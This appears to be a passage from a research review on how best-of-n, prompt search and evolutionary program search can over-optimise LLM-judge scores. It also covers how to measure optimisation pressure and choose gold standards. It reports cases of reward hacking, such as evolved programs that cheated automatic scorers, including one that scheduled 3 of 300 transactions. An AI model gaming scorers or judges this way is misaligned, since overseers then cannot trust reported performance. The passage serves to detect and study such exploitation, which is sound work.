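A better test of the first step is whether the judge tends to prefer the better of two outputs. Going from one sample to two changes the expected gold score by exactly half the average difference in gold score between the output the judge prefers and the one it rejects. Yano and colleagues use a version of this test for right and wrong answers.

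Khalaf and colleagues' claim that the gold score changes direction at most once is also too broad, because they allow any bounded gold score. Suppose gold is 1 for outputs between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the proxy ranking and for the top 1%, and 0 for everything else. Best-of-n then has an expected gold score of 0.41 at n = 1, 0.42 at n = 2, 0.12 at n = 10 and almost 1 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. Gui and colleagues' result allows for this, because $Q$ changes direction more than once here. A single peak is guaranteed only when $Q$ rises once and then falls, and only then is it safe to stop increasing n at the first drop in gold.

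To make the gold score fall, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and treated a reward model's scores as gold. The proxy matched gold except at the top of the range, where they reversed it so that better summaries got lower proxy scores. They varied the reversed region from the top 20% to the top 5%. As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Errors at the top are therefore enough to cause a decline, but because the experimenters introduced these errors themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often real proxies have them.

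A second experiment used small proxies trained on a gold model's preferences, some with a quarter of the labels flipped. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell. Where a proxy disagreed with gold throughout, it was best not to select at all.

Their method for finding the peak, HedgeTune, needs a set of outputs with both proxy and gold scores. It converts each proxy score to a place $u$ in the ranking, writes $r(u)$ for the gold score there, and finds the n at which a slightly larger n would bring no further gain:

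$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

In the toy example the solution is $\sqrt{156}$, or about 12.5, which agrees with the peak at 12 and 13. Khalaf and colleagues also apply the method to soft best-of-n, which picks among the samples at random but favours those with higher proxy scores. They use it to set how strong that preference should be. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n reached a gold score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 samples onwards.

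HedgeTune needs gold scores only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or an expensive reward model, but a judge that is already the proxy can't also supply the gold scores. The calculation also relies on a formula for how n changes the distribution of winners, and prompt search has no equivalent formula.

### Comparing weights, selection and persistent text

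In a September 2026 paper, Wahi asks whether some ways of optimising are inherently more vulnerable than others. The paper compares changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising persistent text, such as a reused prompt. It contains mathematics and a numerical illustration but no new language-model experiments.

Its main bound assumes that the size of the proxy–gold gap never exceeds some non-decreasing function $\varepsilon(d)$, where $d$ here is the KL divergence from the starting system (not its square root). If a method can move at most $D$ nats, its gap is then at most $\varepsilon(D)$. A more concrete version needs only that the judge's errors lie within a range of width $M$:

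$$|g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)|\le M\sqrt{d/2}.$$

When both scores run from 0 to 1, $M$ can be as large as 2. A change of 0.02 nats can alter the gap by at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, which is no help if the gap started at zero, since the gap can't exceed 1 anyway. Best-of-four already has a KL bound of 0.64 nats, so the guarantee stops being useful after very little selection.

Wahi also proves that if one method can produce every system that a second method can, the first method's worst possible gap is at least as large as the second's. This result covers only what each method could produce, so a real search through a huge set may still miss an exploit that a narrower search finds quickly. It also doesn't show that training weights is always riskier than editing prompts, because someone would first have to show that training can produce every system that prompt editing can.

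Distance alone doesn't determine how methods rank by worst-case gap either. Wahi's counterexample has three equally likely outputs, all with a gold score of 0. The judge gives the second output a score of 1 and the others 0, so the gap starts at one third. Method A can move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.280 nats. Method B can move only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a distance of 0.013 nats. B still has the larger worst-case gap, 0.40 against one third, because it moves towards the output that the judge overrates. The gold score stays at 0 throughout, so the example shows a
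 difference in the gap, not a decline in quality.

The numerical illustration extends the five-output model in which best-of-n failed on two rare, overrated outputs. Wahi adds a flexible optimiser, which can assign any probabilities to the five outputs, and a restricted family that represents prompts, which can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. With the rare errors, the gold score under the flexible optimiser rose from 0.31 to 0.67 and then fell to 0.40, similar to the pattern under best-of-n. Under the restricted family, it levelled off at about 0.60 because the family couldn't put all the probability on the rarest output, which the judge scored highest.

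Wahi then moved the judge's largest error to the most common output, which was worthless but which the judge scored at 0.90. The restricted family now ended with a gold score of 0.04 and a proxy score of 0.87. Its limits had protected it earlier because the exploit was out of reach, but they didn't help once the exploit was close to the starting point. Real prompts don't shift probabilities along one fixed direction, so these numbers don't estimate the scores that prompt search would produce.

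### Two predictions for prompt search

One prediction is that prompt search will exploit the judge early. A prompt edit applies to every input, and Gao and colleagues note that a well-aimed change can have a large effect even when the KL divergence is small. In the three-output example, suppose a new instruction makes half of all outputs exploits and keeps the other two in the same proportion to each other. The average proxy score rises from 56.0 to 75.5, so the search accepts the edit, while the gold score falls from 55.9 to 38.0. Best-of-n would need nearly 700 samples to return the exploit half the time, but a prompt search could reach that rate in one step, with no earlier rise in the gold score as a warning.

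Averaging over tasks makes this more plausible. Prompt search usually compares candidates by their mean score on a batch of tasks, so independent errors on individual outputs tend to cancel. But a bias towards a phrase or format doesn't cancel if the prompt produces that phrase or format every time.

The opposing prediction is that the damage will be limited. The model's weights are fixed, so the search can only reach behaviour that a prompt can elicit, and only if the proposer can write that prompt. If the judge's worst errors lie outside that range, both scores should level off as the search runs out of useful edits. A limit on prompt length doesn't guarantee this because, as Wahi points out, it makes the number of possible prompts finite without usefully bounding how much they change behaviour. The plateau could also be low, as it was when the judge overrated the most common output.

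With early exploitation, the gold score would drop suddenly after an accepted edit while the proxy score jumped. With limited reach, both scores would stay flat while the search kept trying candidates. A single run could show both patterns, with one bad edit followed by a long plateau, so an experiment needs a gold score for every accepted prompt, not just the last one.

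## How much optimisation pressure has a search over prompts or programs applied?

A Goodhart curve needs a measure of optimisation pressure for its horizontal axis. For best-of-n, the number of draws works, but a search that keeps rewriting a prompt has no equivalent number. Possible measures include the number of rewrites, the tokens used, the final score and how much the prompt differs from the original, but the same run can look mild on one of these and extreme on another.

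### Counting candidates, generations and judge calls

The number of candidates scored is the closest equivalent to n, and every search log records it, but a search can score many candidates and keep none. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) compares prompt-search methods at fixed budgets. GEPA returned its five-word starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs with 250 calls, but in only 5% of runs with 1,000 calls. The average gold score at 250 calls could therefore make the judge look hard to exploit when most runs had not changed the prompt.

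Searches that make the same number of proposals can also differ in how strongly they select. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a language model wrote programs that control how a mobile network shares its capacity, and every method made 64 proposals per run. Prompting the model without feedback gained little after the first proposals, while the evolutionary methods, which build on earlier high scorers, kept improving.

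Generation counts are harder to compare because a generation can be any size. The evolutionary runs in that experiment had 16 initial programs and then 12 rounds of four, whereas JET tried one rewrite in each of its 40 rounds. A generation count is only useful for comparing runs of the same method at the same settings.

The number of judge calls depends on both how many candidates the search tried and how carefully it scored them. Three hundred calls could mean a hundred prompts scored on three tasks each, which is a wide and noisy selection, or three prompts scored on a hundred tasks each. Agrawal and colleagues matched GEPA's rollouts (attempts at a task) to those of MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, to within 10.15%. That makes the comparison fair in rollouts, but it doesn't equalise the number of prompts each method chose from. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) uses a coarser unit,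 full passes over a validation set, and gives its own methods 20 and GEPA 30. The paper states that this is not an equal-cost comparison.

### The score reached and the size of the edit

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning were most alike when compared along the proxy score. This measure also suits searches over prompts and programs, provided the judge stays the same throughout.

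This axis has two weaknesses with LLM judges. Many judges use a bounded scale, which compresses the axis near the maximum, so the gold score could fall a lot while the judge's average rises only from 9.6 to 9.7. The winner's recorded score is also partly luck, so a run's position on the axis should come from rescoring the winner on fresh items.

Edit distance, the amount of text changed from the original, is easy to compute and needs no access to the model, but it is a poor measure of optimisation pressure. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour substantially while a long addition does little, and that a cap on edits per round doesn't cap the total. Large differences in wording can also have little effect. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) compared machine-optimised prompts with natural-language counterparts and found that the model's internal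 predictions diverged in the middle layers, then converged in the last few.

### KL divergence for a prompt

A better measure of change looks at the outputs. Let $q(y\mid p,x)$ be the probability that the fixed model gives output $y$ to task $x$ under prompt $p$, and let $p_0$ be the baseline prompt. Wahi defines the prompt's distance from the baseline as the average KL divergence over tasks, which is

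$$d(p,p_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid p,x)}\big[\log q(y\mid p,x)-\log q(y\mid p_0,x)\big].$$

We can estimate the KL divergence of the new prompt's output distribution from the baseline's by sampling outputs with the new prompt on a set of tasks. For each output, we take its log-probability under the new prompt and subtract the log-probability the model gives the same output for the same task under the baseline prompt. The estimate is the average of these differences. If four outputs give differences of 9, 4, −2 and 5 nats, the estimate is 4 nats.

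Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimator is unbiased but noisy, and can be negative even though the true KL divergence never is. Their alternative still uses sampled text, but it computes the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position and adds up the results. It has the same expected value, and its variance is never higher. They tested it on a fine-tuned GPT-2 rather than on prompts, but the mathematics is the same.

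Even a perfect estimate includes drift that has nothing to do with selection, as KL does in reinforcement learning. Suppose a new prompt tells the model to end every answer with a fixed sign-off that has a probability of $e^{-20}$ under the baseline. That alone adds 20 nats. By the best-of-n formula, selection would need about 1.3 billion draws to move that far, yet the sign-off may affect neither the judge nor the quality of the work. (If the decoder excludes unlikely tokens altogether, the baseline probability may be zero, and then the divergence is infinite.)

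The more common obstacle is access to log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that 164 of 710 working endpoints (23%) on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many providers, returned them. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), OpenAI has withdrawn them for its reasoning models, Google has disabled them on Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic has never offered them.

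To calculate induced KL, the model must also score text that the experimenter supplies, because the baseline term depends on it. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some closed services return probabilities only for text the model has just written. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no known closed model that has offered scoring of supplied text since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1. In practice, this calculation therefore requires an open-weight model. For very short outputs, such as labels, an experimenter can instead sample many times under each prompt and compare frequencies. This doesn't work for long text, because almost every output is unique.

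Divergence is harder to measure for programs that call tools. An agent program's output is a whole sequence of model calls, tool calls and results. Wahi notes that a clean comparison requires the environment and available actions to stay fixed, but program search often changes the actions. If a rewrite adds a search tool, the old program could never have called it, so the baseline probability of that call is zero. If a rewrite splits one model call into three, the old program has no matching calls under which to score the new text. For a program that always returns the same answer to a given input, such as a scheduler, the divergence between two versions is either zero or infinite. One could compare only the distributions of final answers, but that requires many runs of each version and answers short enough to recur.

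### A whole curve from one pool of random prompts

Optimisation pressure has a clean definition in one kind of prompt search, where the proposer generates N prompts independently, from the same instructions and with no feedback from scores. If each prompt is given a proxy score and a gold score, the pool gives the expected gold score of the best-of-n prompt for every n up to N.

The calculation uses the same estimator as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curves. It comes from *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI's work on a model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, and it averages over every possible subset of size n. Sort the prompts from lowest to highest proxy score and let $g_i$ be the gold score of the $i$-th. That prompt wins a subset if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ prompts below it, so

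$$\hat{G}(n)=\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i.$$

With four prompts and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. From lowest-ranked to highest, the prompts win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of these pairs, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Suppose their proxy scores are 60, 65, 70 and 80, and their gold scores, in the same order, are 50, 58, 66 and 54.

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy score | Expected proxy score | Expected gold score |
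|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 68.8 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 74.2 | 58.7 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 77.5 | 57.0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |

Four prompts are enough to plot a Goodhart curve, but too few to trust it. The last row depends on a single prompt, and in any pool the estimate becomes less reliable as n approaches N, so N should be several times the largest n of interest. If the judge gives several prompts the same score, each should be assigned the group's average gold score, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random.

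The subsets must also be drawn without replacement. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) plotted a similar curve for the best of n random hyperparameter settings, using a formula that allows repeats. With N = 4 and n = 2, allowing repeats would cut the top prompt's weight from 8/16 to 7/16 and so understate the selection. Dodge and colleagues make no claims for n larger than the pool, and the same limit is sensible here.

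In random search, n also limits how far the outputs can move. The best-of-n formula caps the KL divergence between the chosen prompt and a random draw from the proposer, and the outputs can't diverge by more than the prompts do. For the best of 64, the cap is about 3.2 nats. Computing the cap requires no log-probabilities, but it applies only to distance from the proposer's average prompt, and the distance from the original baseline prompt could be much larger.

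### Adaptive search needs repeated runs

GEPA and JET build new candidates from earlier ones that scored well, so the candidates aren't independent, and a random subset of the log doesn't represent any search that could have happened. Each run gives only one search path, so estimating the average path takes many complete runs.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary program searches on five optimisation tasks, 40 times each, for 200 iterations per run. Treating each run as an independent draw, they computed the expected best score from any number of runs k stopped at any depth of t iterations, averaging over subsets of runs as in the *WebGPT* method. An experimenter with gold scores could do the same by ranking the runs by proxy score at depth t and applying the weights above to their gold scores.

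Pressure in an adaptive search has at least two dimensions, the number of runs and the number of iterations per run, and they aren't interchangeable. On a task called PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, the best allocation was four runs of 196 iterations for the EvoX method and 36 runs of 22 for OpenEvolve. Both allocations produce about 800 candidates, so that total doesn't fully describe either search. On Cloudcast, EvoX had the lowest expected score of the three methods with one run and the highest with 40.

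### Tokens and the independent-sampling control

To test whether adaptive feedback makes a search more prone to exploit the judge, an experimenter needs a control that samples independently on the same budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that researchers should match budgets by number of tokens instead of number of candidates.

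They replayed 600 logged runs, covering five tasks and three search methods with GPT-5-mini as the proposer. Two tasks were mathematical (packing circles in a square, and Heilbronn's problem of placing points in a triangle). The others were a scheduler for serving language models (PRISM), a planner for broadcasting data (Cloudcast) and a transaction scheduler. The control was a pool of 8,000 programs per task, each written from the task description alone. An evolved candidate used between 15,600 and 38,600 tokens, depending on method and task, while a control program used between 4,100 and 6,000. The average ratio was 5.7. Evolved candidates used more because the proposer's prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, both of which grow during the run. Counting model calls instead of candidates hardly corrects for this, since later calls are longer too.

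The table shows the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, as a range across the three methods. Oved and colleagues first removed programs that cheated the scorer.

| Task | Equal candidates | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
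| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage claimed for these systems is often an artefact of how the search budget is counted, but their own figures support this only weakly. At equal candidates, 11 of the 15 were already within 5%, and switching to equal tokens lowered the mean ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Removing programs that scored well without doing the task mattered far more. One method's apparent fivefold lead in transaction scheduling came from a program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions, and without such programs its ratio at equal tokens was 1.02. The size of the advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's mean lead at equal tokens on the three systems tasks was 30%.

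The difference in cost matters more for finding exploits than for average performance. When a search candidate costs 5.7 times as much as an independent draw, the control for a search that scores 200 candidates should be about 1,140 independent draws. If one draw in a thousand exploits the judge, 200 draws have an 18% chance of including an exploit and 1,140 have a 68% chance. An experimenter who matched the number of candidates instead of the cost could easily attribute to adaptive feedback an exploit that plain sampling would have found for the same money.

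Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared methods at equal dollar cost instead. With $20 per problem, independent sampling equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary program search, on four of nine mathematical problems, although the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run on each. Their circle-packing results also show why the control must start from the same prompt as the search. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt and in one of three without them.

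None of these comparisons involved an LLM judge, which uses tokens of its own. These are worth reporting separately, because using more tokens on each verdict may improve the selection without adding any candidates. Token counts also measure how much compute a search used rather than how much pressure it applied. The program that skipped 297 transactions appeared early and after few tokens, so its lead was 5.06 whether candidates or tokens were held equal. An experimenter should therefore also compare the search and its control at the same proxy score, where a lower gold score for one means it gained more of its proxy score from the judge's mistakes.

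### What to save during the run

No single axis is good enough to choose in advance, so the log should hold enough data for the experimenter to change axes later. Oved and colleagues could recalculate the cost of old runs because their logs held token counts for every model call and a score and timestamp for every program. But the logs were not enough to check validity on two tasks, where they had to run programs again to find the cheats. Seven of the winning Cloudcast programs would no longer run.

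A search scored by an LLM judge should log each candidate's full text, its parent, the judge's score on each item, and the tokens spent. It should also save the outputs, since a provider may withdraw the model that wrote them. Gold measurement can then wait until the search is over. Checkpoints at doubling budgets (1, 2, 4, 8 candidates and so on) work well when each doubling adds roughly the same amount of selection. Between checkpoints, only candidates that set a new highest judge score need a gold score to complete the curve. When Oved and colleagues checked validity this way, they re-ran about six programs per search instead of 200.

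The discarded candidates are also worth keeping, because a log of only the winners can't show whether a late decline in gold score came from the judge or the proposer. If some candidates rejected during the decline have higher gold scores than the winner, the judge rejected better candidates. If none do, the proposer had stopped producing better ones, and a more accurate judge would not have prevented the decline.

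## What can serve as the gold standard?

The candidates saved from a search still need gold scores, and an experimenter can get them in four ways.

| Gold standard | What it measures | Cost | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | What the raters think of the output | High, and due again for every checkpoint | Raters disagree, and may share the judge's tastes |
| Held-out judge | What another model makes of the output | Low | Shares errors with the judge that guided the search |
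| Verified correctness | Whether the output passes a fixed check | Low once the check exists | Ignores everything outside the check and passes some wrong outputs |
| Synthetic gold | A score that the experimenter has defined as the truth | Low | May differ from what people want |

### Human ratings

Peer review shows how little qualified raters can agree. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) examines 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. Human reviewers' overall scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.264. The correlation was 0.210 for accepted papers and 0.408 for rejected ones, although only 26 of the rejected papers had more than one review. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that accepted papers are harder to tell apart because all of them meet a minimum standard. Candidates could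 likewise become harder to tell apart late in a search, when all the remaining ones are fairly good.

Agreement was lower still at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 across 112,180 pairs of reviews. But people agree much more on some tasks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) puts human agreement at a kappa of 0.92 on PandaLM, a dataset in which annotators choose the better of two replies. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So it's worth measuring agreement on the task at hand before deciding how many ratings to buy.

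If each rating is the output's quality plus random error, low agreement between raters makes a gold curve less precise but doesn't bias it, because the expected error is zero at every checkpoint. A correlation of 0.264 between raters then means that quality accounts for 26.4% of the variance in single ratings, so the experimenter needs about 3.8 times as many rated outputs as with perfect raters for the same precision. With 400 outputs per checkpoint, each rated once, the 95% interval for the change between two checkpoints is ±0.27 standard deviations of quality, compared with ±0.14 for perfect raters, so a fall of 0.2 could easily go undetected.

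For a fixed number of ratings, one rating on each of many outputs gives a more precise average than several ratings on each of a few. Some outputs still need two ratings so that agreement can be measured. Picking the highest point on a noisy curve biases the estimated peak upward, because that point is partly luck. A flat gold curve can then look as if it peaked and fell. Rating a fresh sample of outputs from the apparent peak removes this bias.

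The more serious problem is raters who reward the same irrelevant features as the judge. If hurried raters and an LLM judge both give higher scores to confident prose, a search that adds confident prose will raise both scores, and hiring more raters will make the human average more precise without removing the bias. Baumann and colleagues argue that human errors are safer because they are spread across people with different expertise and partly cancel, but this applies only to errors that differ from person to person. Hatzel and colleagues had a model edit papers to raise an LLM reviewer's scores, but didn't test whether the edits would also raise human reviewers' scores.

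### Errors that two judges share

A held-out judge is much cheaper than a panel of people, and it can score every checkpoint. Its weakness is that it may make the same mistakes as the judge that guided the search. As before, the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus an error $Z$. Let the held-out score be $X+W$, with both errors unrelated to quality. Across outputs, the slope of the held-out score on the proxy score is

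$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Cov}(Z,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

Without the covariance, this slope reduces to the earlier fraction, the gain in true quality per point of proxy score. With variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, the slope is 0.75 for the held-out score and 0.5 for true quality. If the search raises the proxy score by 2 points, the held-out score rises by 1.5 points and true quality by 1, so the experimenter measures a gap of 0.5 points when the real gap is 1 point.

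The formula doesn't include $\mathrm{Var}(W)$, the variance of the held-out judge's error, so a more accurate judge is a better gold standard only if its errors covary less with the proxy's. In the example, a judge with a quarter of the error variance would overstate the gain by the same amount if its errors were perfectly correlated with the proxy's.

Shared error can also hide a decline altogether. In the earlier three-output example, an exploit with a gold score of 20 pulled the average gold score down to 42 at best-of-1,000. Suppose a held-out judge scores the other two outputs correctly. If it gives the exploit 60, the average of its scores peaks near 79 and falls to 67, which understates the decline but still shows it. If it gives the exploit 85, the average climbs to 83 and the experimenter sees no decline.

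### How much error judges share

Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, but AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human ones. Two human reviewers of the same paper reached only 0.14 in this sample, so the low AI-human correlation isn't by itself evidence against the models. A fairer test is whether the models agree with each other more than their agreement with people can explain. GPT's scores correlated at 0.26 with the human scores and Claude's at 0.12. If the models shared only a response to the quality that human reviewers also respond to, their scores would correlate at about $0.26\times0.12/0.14$, or 0.22. So roughly half of the 0.49 comes from something the models share with each other but not with the reviewers. This estimate is rough, and Baumann and colleagues urge caution about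 correlations from 60 papers. The shared element could even be a merit that human reviewers overlook.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured LLM judges' shared errors against trusted labels. On 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models and judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better response 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Among frontier models, choosing a judge from another company made no visible difference. The average error correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

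The small open-weight judges were right just 66% of the time, but the correlation between a frontier judge's errors and a small judge's was only 0.07. For right-or-wrong verdicts, these figures give an error covariance of about 0.041 between two of the three frontier judges and 0.009 between a frontier judge and a small one. A small judge would therefore give a noisier gold curve, but one less affected by a frontier judge's mistakes. Scoring more outputs can average out the noise but not the shared mistakes. These errors were measured on ordinary pairs, though, and a search may find outputs on which the judges' errors overlap more.

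A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is the same as for

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' ten open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges were worth 1.4.

Using a different kind of grader may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and decision models, a cheaper and faster type of automated grader, made correlated errors and agreed with one another more than with the labels. Some of this apparent shared error may come from the labels, through unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. The data could not distinguish these causes from a real weakness shared by the judges.

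When a search optimizes a judge's score on one criterion, such as style, the same judge's score on another, such as correctness, may also be a poor gold standard. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges score five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of difficult user questions. In one setting, most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so a separate score for correctness added very little to the score for style.

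### What changes when the judge is replaced

Experimenters often choose the largest or newest available model as the held-out judge, assuming it is better. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping the candidate responses fixed and changing only the judge. They used four datasets, four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series. Only two of 18 comparisons between neighbouring judges showed a gain that remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. On PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter model was no more accurate than the smallest (0.769 against 0.779), and no single judge was best on every dataset.

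So an experimenter should check a held-out judge, whatever its size or release date, against human or verified labels for the task. The same version of the judge should then score every checkpoint, because changing judges partway along the curve could make the scores rise or fall even if the outputs had not changed.

Stronger judges in the audit were less biased, but some bias remained. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, so comparisons by a held-out judge should randomise the order or run in both orders. Asking the same judge repeatedly improved accuracy only slightly. On LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with a majority of five. Errors in repeated samples from one judge were correlated at between 0.66 and 0.97. Juries of different model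 families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

High consistency is no evidence that a judge is accurate. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two judges in production use that had severe position bias despite consistency above 0.95.

### Can a system absorb its evaluator?

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, makes a broader objection to automated gold standards, based on systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. Researchers compare an LLM judge with human assessors on existing systems and find good agreement. Developers then build similar judges into their systems, for example to rerank documents. The systems improve by human standards too, but the agreement was measured only on systems without a built-in judge. The new systems already select for what the judge rewards, so their scores partly reflect access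 to the judge's signal. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results from BM25, a classic keyword-ranking method, which would give BM25 a perfect score without making it a perfect search engine.

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a concrete case in which some evaluators check an answer for "nuggets", short pieces of information that a good answer should contain, and developers have begun to build the same method into the systems being evaluated. This can genuinely improve the systems, but it can also make the evaluation circular.

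Dietz argues that ensembles, hidden labels and varied prompts don't remove the problem, because developers can build any of them into the system too. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* makes the argument more plainly and extends it to judges from different model families. Only human judgment stays outside the system, since nobody can install it as a reusable component. A reward model tries to make human judgment reusable, but it copies human preferences imperfectly, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* showed that people's ratings can fall as a system optimises for the reward model's score.

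The argument concerns a whole field over several cycles of development, and it applies less strongly to a single search. A held-out judge that scores a saved log after the run can't influence that run. But if the experimenter keeps rerunning the search with new settings until the held-out score looks good, that score becomes a second proxy and the judge is no longer independent. The proposer may also already write in a style that both judges score highly.

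A held-out judge can still reveal an exploit that works only on the judge that guided the search. Even when an exploit partly works on both judges, it can raise their scores by different amounts. For example, when Baumann and colleagues had GPT models rewrite papers, scores from GPT reviewers tended to rise more than scores from Claude.

### Verified correctness

Some tasks have answers that a program can check. The experimenter can compare a final answer with a known one, run code against tests, or use a proof checker to verify each step of a formal proof. A well-built check gives the same result every time, however confidently the answer is worded.

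Answer keys also let researchers measure shared mistakes directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers in place of the key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models had made the same mistake.

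Verified correctness is a limited gold standard because it covers very little of what people use LLM judges for. Tests can show that a program returns the right output on certain inputs, but not that its documentation is clear. Tasks with checkable answers also need an LLM judge least. A search that fails to exploit a judge on maths problems may still exploit the same judge on essays, where the judge has no calculation to check.

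A verifier can also pass wrong outputs. Suppose it passes every correct output and a fraction $f$ of the incorrect ones. If a fraction $c$ of outputs is correct, the measured pass rate is

$$c+f(1-c).$$

A constant $f$ does little harm, because the pass rate still falls whenever correctness $c$ falls. But if $f$ grows during the search, it can hide a drop in correctness. With $c=0.60$ and $f=0.05$, the pass rate is 62%. If the search later reaches $c=0.55$ and $f=0.20$, the pass rate is 64%, so the gold curve rises even though correctness has fallen.

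This can happen even if the search has no access to the verifier. If the judge gives higher scores to short, simple code and the tests cover only common inputs, the search will favour programs that pass the tests but ignore uncommon inputs, and the verifier becomes another proxy. In the search logs that Oved and colleagues checked, the program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions got its high score from an automatic scorer, with no LLM judge involved. Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but they only confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a valid proof of the wrong statement will pass. Inspecting a sample of passing outputs by hand at each checkpoint gives an estimate of $f$ and shows whether it is growing.

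### A gold standard chosen by the experimenter

The synthetic-gold design from the reward-model experiments could also work with prompted judges. For example, the gold score could come from a large model with a checklist of twenty requirements, and the proxy score from a small model given only ten of them. The experimenter then knows which requirements the proxy leaves out and can measure how far the search results fall short on them. But like the proxies that Khalaf and colleagues altered, this design can't show how common such flaws are in ordinary judges.

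Planting known errors is useful for testing other measurements. Hossain and colleagues added failures to their panel of judges. The measured error correlation rose, as expected, when many judges failed on the same examples, but it could fall when the failures were concentrated in a small group of judges, even as the majority verdict became less reliable. A low average correlation is therefore not enough to show that a panel is reliable.

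A similar test would work for any of the other gold standards. Before the main experiment, the experimenter could insert outputs that have a known defect and that the proxy judge scores too highly, then check whether the human raters, the held-out judge or the tests mark them down. If they don't, they are unlikely to detect the same defect in outputs found by search.

### Reading agreement and divergence

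If the proxy score keeps rising while the held-out score stays flat or falls, and fresh items have ruled out luck, the search has most likely exploited the proxy judge. But the same pattern could appear if the search produced work beyond the held-out judge's ability. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges understate the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong. This risk is greater with a small judge chosen for its independence.

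When the search judge's score and a held-out judge's score both rise, quality may have improved, or the search may have found a weakness that both judges share. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all searches exploit their judge, and that the held-out judge diverges in 50% of those searches and in 5% of the others. Divergence then raises the probability that a search exploited its judge from 50% to 91%, while agreement lowers it only to 34%.

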